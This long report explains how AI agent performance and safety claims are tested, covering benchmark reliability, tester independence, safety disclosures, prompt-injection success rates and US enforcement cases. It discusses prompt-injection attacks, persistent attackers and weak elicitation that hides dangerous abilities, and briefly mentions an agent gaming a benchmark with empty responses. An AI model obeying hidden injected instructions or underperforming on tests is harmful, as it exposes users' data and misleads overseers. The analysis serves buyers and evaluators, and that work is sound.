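| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

Here the finished products did worse than the plain harness, the opposite of what CAIS found with GPT-5.4. Claude Code and Codex were also about four times as fast and cost half as much or less, so their normal settings may simply do less work on each task. Many buyers would accept a slightly lower success rate at that price. (Speed doesn't explain the result for Factory, which took almost as long as the plain harness.)

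Vals AI has since stopped running this benchmark on new models because the best scores are near the maximum. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 tasks (97%), so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit had found faulty. Outsiders can't tell from repeating the test how much of such a score comes from skill and how much from leaked answers.

Artificial Analysis runs the broadest of these comparisons of finished coding agents. Its index averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks and three attempts at each task, according to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. BestHub's *2026 AI Coding Agent Benchmark* reports that in the index's first version, from May 2026, Cursor's command-line agent led with 61 points and Claude Code scored 60, both using Claude Opus 4.7.

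Artificial Analysis has published eight versions of the index since May, so later results are not comparable with earlier ones. Even within one version, a product's name doesn't tell readers which model was tested. Artificial Analysis' *Devin CLI vs. OpenCode* gives Devin's command-line agent 36 points and OpenCode 40, but Devin ran GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenCode ran GLM-5.3 at maximum effort, so the difference could come entirely from the models.

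Even the best products can still score poorly on new tasks. Snorkel AI tests whether agents can keep code correct and clean, using 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. On its strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 16% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 14%. On the most lenient measure, the same runs scored 69% and 74%, so the choice of measure changed which product came first.

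None of these comparisons covers finished customer-service products such as Fin or Agentforce. Buyers of these products have little evidence beyond vendors' resolution rates and customers' own accounts. Buyers of Devin in early 2025 had similarly limited evidence, such as Answer.AI's trial of 20 tasks.

### How independent the testers are

Most outside testers have some tie to the industry they test. Foundations and Princeton fund HAL, but OpenAI and Google gave it free use of their models, and its many authors include employees of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Xue and colleagues received gifts from several companies, including Amazon. Vals AI calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" in *About Vals*. It raised $40 million in August 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Artificial Analysis sells advice and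 custom benchmarking to customers that include technology providers, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*.

These ties don't show that any particular score is biased, and a tester that sells its judgement loses customers if people stop believing it. The risk of bias is probably greater in what testers choose to test and publish than in how they calculate scores, because outsiders can't see a comparison that a tester dropped to keep a client happy.

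Vendors also control access. Vals AI can produce results within hours of getting access to a model, according to a16z's *Investing in Vals*, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model. In February 2026, SWE-bench's leaderboard lacked OpenAI's best coding model, and Willison suggested this was because OpenAI hadn't yet made it available through its API. Even a tester with access may not get the product that customers get. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers switch to a different model under the same name without notice. Artificial Analysis uses "mystery shopper" accounts, according to Audible's *Artificial Analysis*. These accounts should make it harder for a provider to give the tester special treatment.

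Some tests come from companies that sell a competing product. One of the three parts of the Artificial Analysis index uses tasks, grading rules and integrity checks from Cognition, whose agent Devin appears in the same index. The tasks aren't public, which protects against leaks, but Cognition could use them to improve Devin while its rivals couldn't. Devin's score of 18 on that part shows no sign of this, though the score is hard to interpret because Devin ran on a cheap model. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also help grade the attempts, including those by the two companies' own agents.

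Testers with no commercial interest still make mistakes. HAL's team had to discard its τ-bench results from one harness because the harness contained examples from the test. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a benchmark's developers audited their own work and found that a script without a language model scored 96.8, while two leading models scored 97.5. The grader had checked the form of the answers but not whether the values were right.

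Automatic graders can also overstate how well a finished product performs. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o grade Operator's attempts, it reported a success rate of 71.8%, about 10 points higher than the rate found by people who checked the same attempts. Testers who publish their full logs let others find errors like these. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes to keep the answers out of future training data.

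## Claims that an agent is safe

Most tests that outsiders repeat measure how often an agent succeeds, whereas safety claims are usually about how rarely it does harm, for example by leaking a customer's data, deleting the wrong files or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Other safety claims concern whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers test for these abilities before release, and the largest publish the results in a system card, a report on a system's tests, abilities and risks.

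### When a low score is good news

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, enough time and several attempts. A vendor that wants a high coding score has a strong reason to elicit well. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the developer hopes for a low score, because a high one may force it to delay the release or add restrictions that annoy customers. Weak elicitation on such a test makes the product look safer than it is.

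OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. It had a good reason to investigate the first score, which made its model look weak. If the test had measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, a low score would have made the model look safer, and OpenAI would have had no commercial reason to doubt the score.

Even a serious test can leave doubts about whether it drew out a model's full ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biological risk exercise in which expert teams wrote reports with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders have not yet rated any report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic linked to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. The reports might have scored higher with smoother tools,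 so 3 is better read as a minimum. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it.

Developers don't always gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Skill at finding security flaws is dangerous, but customers also pay for it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. A developer also risks embarrassment if outsiders later get a much higher score, and Anthropic had METR, an outside evaluator, test the same models' ability to do AI research. The worry that a developer didn't try hard enough to bring out an ability is probably greater for abilities that no honest customer wants to buy.

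### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 agent products by the end of 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that anyone could use, that worked with little supervision, and that had either wide public interest or a large or prominent developer. They used documentation, websites, papers and demos to fill in 45 fields for each product, including eight about safety. A second researcher checked every entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes. The researchers didn't test the agents.

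| What the researchers found | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for their models, but those cards don't cover the harness. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once a vendor connects it to a payment system. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour critical to safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model.

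Companies that sell agents for office work often support their safety claims with security certificates. HubSpot, for example, has certificates for data protection and names the firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents, but researchers found no methods or results from that test. Such certificates are useful evidence about how a company stores data, but they provide very little evidence about whether the agent will, for example, email a customer list to the wrong person.

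Missing disclosure doesn't show that a vendor skipped the tests or that its product is dangerous. The Index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent, so the figures of 25 and 23 only describe what vendors published. A vendor may share results with customers privately, or withhold them to avoid helping attackers. However, only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers invited them to. As with missing benchmark scores, silence is more suspicious from a large developer, because large developers almost certainly test their agents.

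When a vendor doesn't disclose its safety results, a buyer has nothing to check, because nobody outside the company can reproduce the results or judge whether they are valid.

In the Index, only nine products had published benchmark scores and at most five had published internal safety results, so most of these vendors published few measurements of any kind. This supports a weaker conclusion than the university's announcement, which says developers share plenty of data on what their agents can do while withholding evidence on safety. The totals of nine and five may not be exact, since the announcement counts 198 fields without public information and the paper counts 227. The Index is also almost a year old and excludes agents built for a single domain, such as coding.

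### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a vendor tests its agent 300 times and it never leaks any data. If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

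If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about 100 times a day.

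| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a vendor with 300 trials and no safety failures can't support a claim that failures are rarer than about 1 in 100. For a task success rate of 80%, 300 trials would be plenty, since they would give the rate to within about 5 points.

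Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much damage each failure does. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day would fail in about a hundred of them. If those failures are clumsy greetings, they hardly matter, but if they are mistaken refunds of $40, the shop loses $4,000 a day.

The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. A vendor might write 30 test situations and run each one ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the 300 trials contain no more information than 30, and the plausible failure rate is about 10%. Real agents fall between this case and full independence, so a vendor should state the number of different situations as well as the number of runs.

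### Unusual users and attackers

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will handle in use. Suppose every test customer writes a short message about one order, but 1% of real customers paste in a long email chain that contains other people's addresses, and the agent leaks an address in half of those conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, the agent would leak addresses in 50 of them. The vendor could run a million tests without finding a leak of this kind, because none of its tests includes an email chain.

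Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the cases that fail and can keep trying. If an attack works on average once in 200 attempts, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This is pass@k for the attacker, so persistent attackers can have a high success rate even if the success rate per attempt is low. Once an attack works on one company's agent, the attacker can try it on all the vendor's other customers.

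Attackers also change their approach after seeing what failed. A test with a fixed set of attacks can't do this, and a developer can train its model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against new ones. Passing such a test, however many times, therefore doesn't establish a limit on what a skilled attacker will achieve. A vendor can validly claim only what a test showed, for example that ten experienced attackers with a week each did not get the agent to leak data.

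### Published rates for hidden instructions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat singled the company out as a developer that publishes numbers on prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions). The table gives some of Anthropic's 2026 figures, most of them from secondary sources.

| Model and setting | Type of test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
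| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | Repeated attempts | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Single attempt | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Repeated attempts | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Repeated attempts | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive attackers | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | Adaptive attackers | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
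| Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios | Outside benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts. A vendor that builds a browser agent on Opus 4.6 could truthfully write that the model resisted every attack in a test of 200 attempts, but that result would not show how well it resists attacks while browsing. In another setting, the success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would have succeeded almost every time, so the model probably resists some attacks reliably and is weak against others.

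Attacks on coding agents may still succeed despite the 0% result for coding. By the rule of three, 200 attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate as high as 1.5%. Opus 4.8, a newer model, had a rate of 2.09% in coding, according to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The newer model may be slightly easier to attack, but stronger attackers are at least as likely an explanation.

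Fable 5's 0.41% is far lower, but how good it is depends on whether it is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread evenly, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 56% chance of getting through at least once. If attackers got through at least once in only 0.41% of the scenarios, the agent is very hard to attack successfully.

How much progress a vendor appears to have made also depends on which earlier model it uses for comparison. Fable 5's rate is a fifth of Opus 4.8's, but the older Mythos Preview was probably safer than both on coding and computer use. Anthropic reported that the new models scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on those tests, and called their vulnerability to attacks broadly comparable to that of the two earlier models.

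Only the Mythos Preview figure in the table comes from outsiders. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Gray Swan ran that test with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The attack success rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts. On the same benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 18% for a single attempt, close to the 17.8% for graphical interfaces. Because the two tests cover different situations, the outside result doesn't replicate Anthropic's own test and is weak confirmation at best. One of Anthropic's system cards reports outside attacks, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty (payments to people who find flaws) under separate headings. This is good practice because each can find weaknesses that the others miss.

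Other developers' agents are hard to compare with these. For Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that acts with almost no supervision, Staufer and colleagues found published research on preventing prompt injection but no safety results for Comet itself. Security researchers found several ways to attack it in 2025. The lack of a figure for Comet does not show that it is safer than Anthropic's agent, even though Anthropic's 78.6% looks alarming.

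An agent can also achieve a low attack success rate by doing less useful work. The agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench would never follow a hidden instruction, but it also couldn't help an airline's customers. A vendor should therefore also publish the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, measured on the same version and with the same safeguards as in the attack test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of misuse of the model as an agent, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic tested but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers should see fewer failures. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, though Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models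 to follow some malicious instructions.

### How test errors reach safety decisions

Developers use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it wrote that such scores inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. It warned that faulty tests can misrepresent "safety cases", the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong for this reason.

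A benchmark with broken tasks could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer adds strict safeguards to any model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model has the skill to solve 80% of them, but 30% of the tasks reject correct solutions, about the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken. If the model fails all the broken tasks and solves 80% of the others, it scores 56%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards.

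Leaked answers cause the opposite error. A model that can solve 50% of the tasks might score 64% because it found some solutions online, and the developer would then add unnecessary safeguards. That is a nuisance for customers but much less dangerous than underestimating the model's ability. A buyer should therefore worry about leaked answers and lenient graders when judging a sales figure, because they inflate it, and about overly strict graders and poor tools when judging a safety claim, because they hide a dangerous ability.

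Faults that hide an ability may also last longer in safety tests. HAL's team corrected Claude Opus 4.5's low score on CORE-Bench after a researcher told them that the model could do better. People are quick to complain when a test makes a good product look bad, but few outsiders can tell when a model has scored too low on a test of weapons-related abilities, partly because developers have good reasons to keep the details of such tests secret.

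Even a sound measurement can be too imprecise to show whether a risk threshold has been crossed. In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 stated that its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its development work in a sustained way. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, according to Mowshowitz. If the threshold is 2, that range is too wide to determine whether the company has crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed its threshold for this risk.

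Developers sometimes revise a safety claim when new evidence arrives. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Outside checks required or promised

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

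| Measure | Outside check | From |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer must report how far outside evaluators took part | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | 2028 |
| White House accord | Company promises to hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |

California's law requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires summaries of the same items. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Neither law kept an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

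Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that lawmakers could still amend, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's findings. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

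An audit like this would check whether a developer follows the law and its own published safety framework. The auditor might not repeat any tests, so a developer with weak tests could pass by running them as promised. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could notice that a developer had left bad results out of a system card, which outsiders can't do today.

The three laws cover few of the agent products that companies buy. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties described here fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only build applications on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The harms are also extreme. In the New York and Illinois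 texts, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far beyond the harm done by an agent that leaks one company's customer list.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A vendor that announces in January that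 it has hired a safety auditor will have kept its promise, but buyers will have no new evidence until the auditor reports and the company publishes the findings.

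## What the law requires of a performance claim

US advertising law applies to every agent product, including the many that the state safety laws don't cover. It requires vendors to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC explained that a company making an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. For example, a vendor might advertise in January, without a reasonable basis, that its agent resolves 80% of tickets, and not measure the rate until March. A result of 82% wouldn't undo the violation, although the FTC often won't pursue a claim that has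 proved true.

The FTC's guide for small businesses defines a reasonable basis for a claim as objective evidence. How much evidence a vendor needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. The claim that a hospital agent "never leaks patient data" should therefore need stronger evidence than the claim that an agent "writes tidy meeting notes". A vendor that cites a level of proof, as in "tests prove", must have at least that level of proof.

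Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't take it as fact, and a seller needs no evidence for it. Air AI, which sold a telephone agent, used both puffery and factual claims in its slogans. "The world's most sophisticated conversational AI" is probably puffery, since there is no agreed way to measure sophistication. The claim that the agent could "do the entire job of a full time agent" is factual, because a buyer can test it by giving the agent the job.

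A slogan that sounds like puffery can still imply a factual claim. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC charged that the chatbot did not live up to claims that it could adequately replace a human lawyer's expertise. The company had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer, or hired lawyers to check its work. The final order, from early 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from claiming, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Cognition used a similar slogan for its agent Devin, the "first AI software engineer", but published Devin's low success rate alongside it, which made the slogan harder to read as a promise to replace an engineer.

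### The case against Air AI

The FTC sued Air AI, five related companies and their three owners in August 2025. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that they cheated customers, many of them small businesses, out of roughly $19 million. They sold an "Access Card", a bundle of coaching and software that usually cost $15,000 to $30,000. They also sold licences, costing up to $100,000, to use the telephone agent and resell it to other businesses.

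Air AI advertised that its agent could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes while sounding like a real human, had "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", and could act on its own in more than 5,000 applications. The company also claimed that the agent needed no management and would outperform an average salesperson from the start.

According to the FTC, some Access Card buyers never got the agent. For others, it often couldn't place calls, book appointments, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. Customers had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months preparing a test agent for a building company, though the agent only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and schedule meetings. It read private sections of its script aloud, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions the script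 didn't cover.

Most of the complaint, however, concerns earnings and refunds:

| Subject | What Air AI claimed | What the FTC alleged | Counts (of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It could replace a full-time employee | It often failed at basic functions | 3 |
| Earnings | One licence holder took in $450,000 in the first 30 days | Most customers made no money | 1, 3, 4 |
| Refunds | Customers would get their money back if they didn't earn double the price within six months | Air AI rarely paid | 2, 3, 4 |

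The third count applies a telemarketing rule and covers only the Access Card. It also includes the earnings and refund claims, so the FTC could have won the whole case without proving anything about the agent. The case is therefore a weak guide to how a court would judge a dispute only about an agent's performance.

Air AI settled in March 2026, before trial. The proposed order includes a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They have to pay $50,000, which is half the price of the most expensive licence and about 0.3% of what customers lost. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product.

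### A real score from the wrong test

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, not an agent, but the case against it concerned a measured score. The company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, to recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result on academic text, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

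The FTC called Workado's 98.3% claim unsubstantiated because the company had no evidence that the figure would hold for marketing copy. The figure may well be reproducible, and it may be valid for research abstracts.

The FTC itself then confused two metrics when it announced the case. It gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, but 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. An official also said the tool did no better than a coin toss. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also recognised about 96% of the human texts, so it did far better than a coin toss.

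Workado's settlement required no payment. Under the order, the company needs competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The order binds only Workado, though buyers of agents would benefit from the same information.

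### An automation rate that left out the workers

Securities law governs what companies tell investors. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against Presto, whose product Presto Voice takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the product eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%.

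Presto counted an order as free of intervention if the restaurant's staff didn't step in. But with the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders. The first version could therefore count as 95% automated under Presto's definition, though most investors would have considered it 0% automated. Some executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors although "AI is doing NONE of the work".

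Presto explained the definition only after learning that the SEC was investigating. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, taking its poor finances into account. The SEC didn't have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough under the provision it used.

Other cases involve no dispute about definitions. The Department of Justice charged the founder of the shopping app nate with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the true automation rate was allegedly "effectively zero percent".

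These rules apply when a company offers or sells securities, so they cover Anthropic's statement in its share-offering documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code. They give agent vendors a strong reason to be careful with figures they show to investors. But a restaurant that bought a drive-through agent because of a figure also shown to investors can't use these rules to get compensation.

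### Enforcement since 2025

The Trump administration has narrowed the FTC's work on AI without ending its cases about false claims. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It concluded that potential misuse by customers didn't mean Rytr had broken the law. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the result as less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against deception.

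DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases that the FTC brought between 2024 and May 2026 over "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the FTC's protection extends to companies that buy agents. In the thirteenth, the FTC alleged that three marketing firms claimed to sell an AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices, but were only reselling email lists. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. In another case, Growth Cave claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). The FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements and set appointments by hand.

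In July 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. According to DiResta's summary, a wrong answer isn't necessarily a violation, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. An example would be a vendor that advertises a 1% error rate after testing its product only on easy questions.

The SEC has become less active overall. It brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its officials now put fraud ahead of lesser violations and have little interest in honest mistakes that a company corrects, but in May 2025 they still called AI washing an immediate priority (DLA Piper, 2025). The Presto order predates this change of policy, but a similar case could probably still succeed because Presto's executives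 knew about the problem and left it uncorrected. A vendor that quickly fixed a careless definition would be less likely to face enforcement.

### When a true number can deceive

A performance claim can be true and still break US law, which also prohibits misleading omissions. Presto is the clearest example of a favourable definition that misled people. Another definition led to a 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces, which sells hospitals software that summarises patient records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting such a low rate would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations. Pieces must now either disclose what such a metric means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Orrick's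 *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing.

Vendors of customer-service agents face a similar risk. A vendor that claims to "solve 80% of customers' problems", but counts people who gave up, would probably be in a weak position. Saying "80% of conversations ended without a request for more help within 24 hours" would be much safer. Defining "solve" on a separate help page carries a risk somewhere between the two, and none of these cases settles whether such a definition is enough.

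Selective reporting of benchmark results is harder to challenge. A vendor that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the 10 it won has made 10 true statements. The FTC would have to show that together they imply a broader claim that is false, such as that the agent is better than its rivals at most tasks. That should be easier if the advertisement calls the agent "the best for business" than if it only gives the 10 scores. The FTC can demand a vendor's unpublished results, but it first needs a reason to investigate, and outsiders rarely know that those results exist.

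A true survey result can also fail to support a claim. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, examined Microsoft's statement that 67% to 75% of Copilot users say they are more productive. It found that the survey showed perceived productivity and was a poor fit for an objective claim, according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025). Perceived and actual productivity can differ, as in METR's first trial, where developers felt faster but worked more slowly. The division can only recommend changes, and the FTC doesn't have to agree with its findings.

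European Union law has a more specific rule for comparisons with competitors. Directive 2006/114/EC, which protects businesses from misleading advertising, requires an advertiser to compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. A vendor that named its rivals and showed only the benchmarks it won might fail the requirement to be representative, even if every score was correct. Courts or authorities can also require the advertiser to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't prove it.

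### What a business buyer can do

A buyer can report a false claim to the FTC or a state attorney general, but shouldn't count on getting money back. DLA Piper explains that if a vendor has violated only the FTC Act and won't settle, the FTC has to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to seek payment. Businesses can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they have to rely on their contract, state law or the law of fraud. At least four private plaintiffs sued Air AI in 2024, and the company defaulted in at least three of those cases. Even a plaintiff who wins by default may collect nothing, since one of Air AI's owners wrote to customers that August that the company was out of cash.

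The substantiation rule is more useful before a purchase. A vendor that follows it had evidence for its figure before advertising it, so a buyer can ask to see that evidence. Waiting for the FTC to obtain it won't help, because the FTC makes such requests in private. The vendor may have good reasons to withhold customers' logs, but it should be able to give the definition, the dates and the number of cases behind the figure.

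The buyer should also save a dated copy of any claim that influences the decision, and have the important claims written into the contract. Vendors can edit their pages, as OpenAI did with its GPT-6 Astra announcement, and in a dispute the buyer may need to prove what the vendor claimed at the time of signing.

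## How a buyer can test a claim

Suppose the staff of an online shop answer all 10,000 support conversations it receives each month. One vendor offers Agent A for $0.50 per conversation and advertises that it resolves 80% of conversations. Another offers Agent B for $1.00 per conversation and advertises 62%. Agent A is cheaper and has the higher advertised rate, but the shop can't tell from the advertisements how many of its own customers' problems either agent would solve, or what the mistakes would cost.

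### Questions to ask before a test

Published rates for a single product can vary so much that they barely help a customer predict its own rate. *The Number on the Slide*, a blog post about comparing support agents, found rates of 76% and 73% for Fin on the vendor's site, and 42% to 50% in customer case studies quoted by a competitor. The competitor had a reason to quote low rates, but the page that advertises Fin's 76% average also lists 58% for Anthropic and 65% to 72% for Lightspeed, which makes software for shops.

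The shop should therefore ask each vendor for more than the average:

- What counts as resolved, and which conversations are in the denominator?
- What range of rates do customers like us get, and how do those rates change over the first 90 days?
- What are the separate rates for answering questions and for actions such as refunds?
- How many "resolved" customers come back about the same problem?
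- Can we read individual conversations that you counted as resolved?
- Will you run the agent on our own past cases?

Fin itself recommends several of these questions and calls the share of conversations reopened within 24 hours the best single indicator of quality. The shop should ask for a figure that covers a longer period and every channel, since a customer waiting for a parcel may phone days later instead of reopening the conversation.

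*The Number on the Slide* treats a refusal to be tested on the buyer's cases as a sign that the vendor expects a bad result. That inference is fair for a vendor that advertises quick self-service testing, as Fin does, but weaker for a start-up that would have to take an engineer off other work to run the test.

Suppose Agent A's vendor answers that it counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. The claim is now clear enough to check, but the shop needs its own test to find out how many problems the agent solves.

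### Designing the acceptance test

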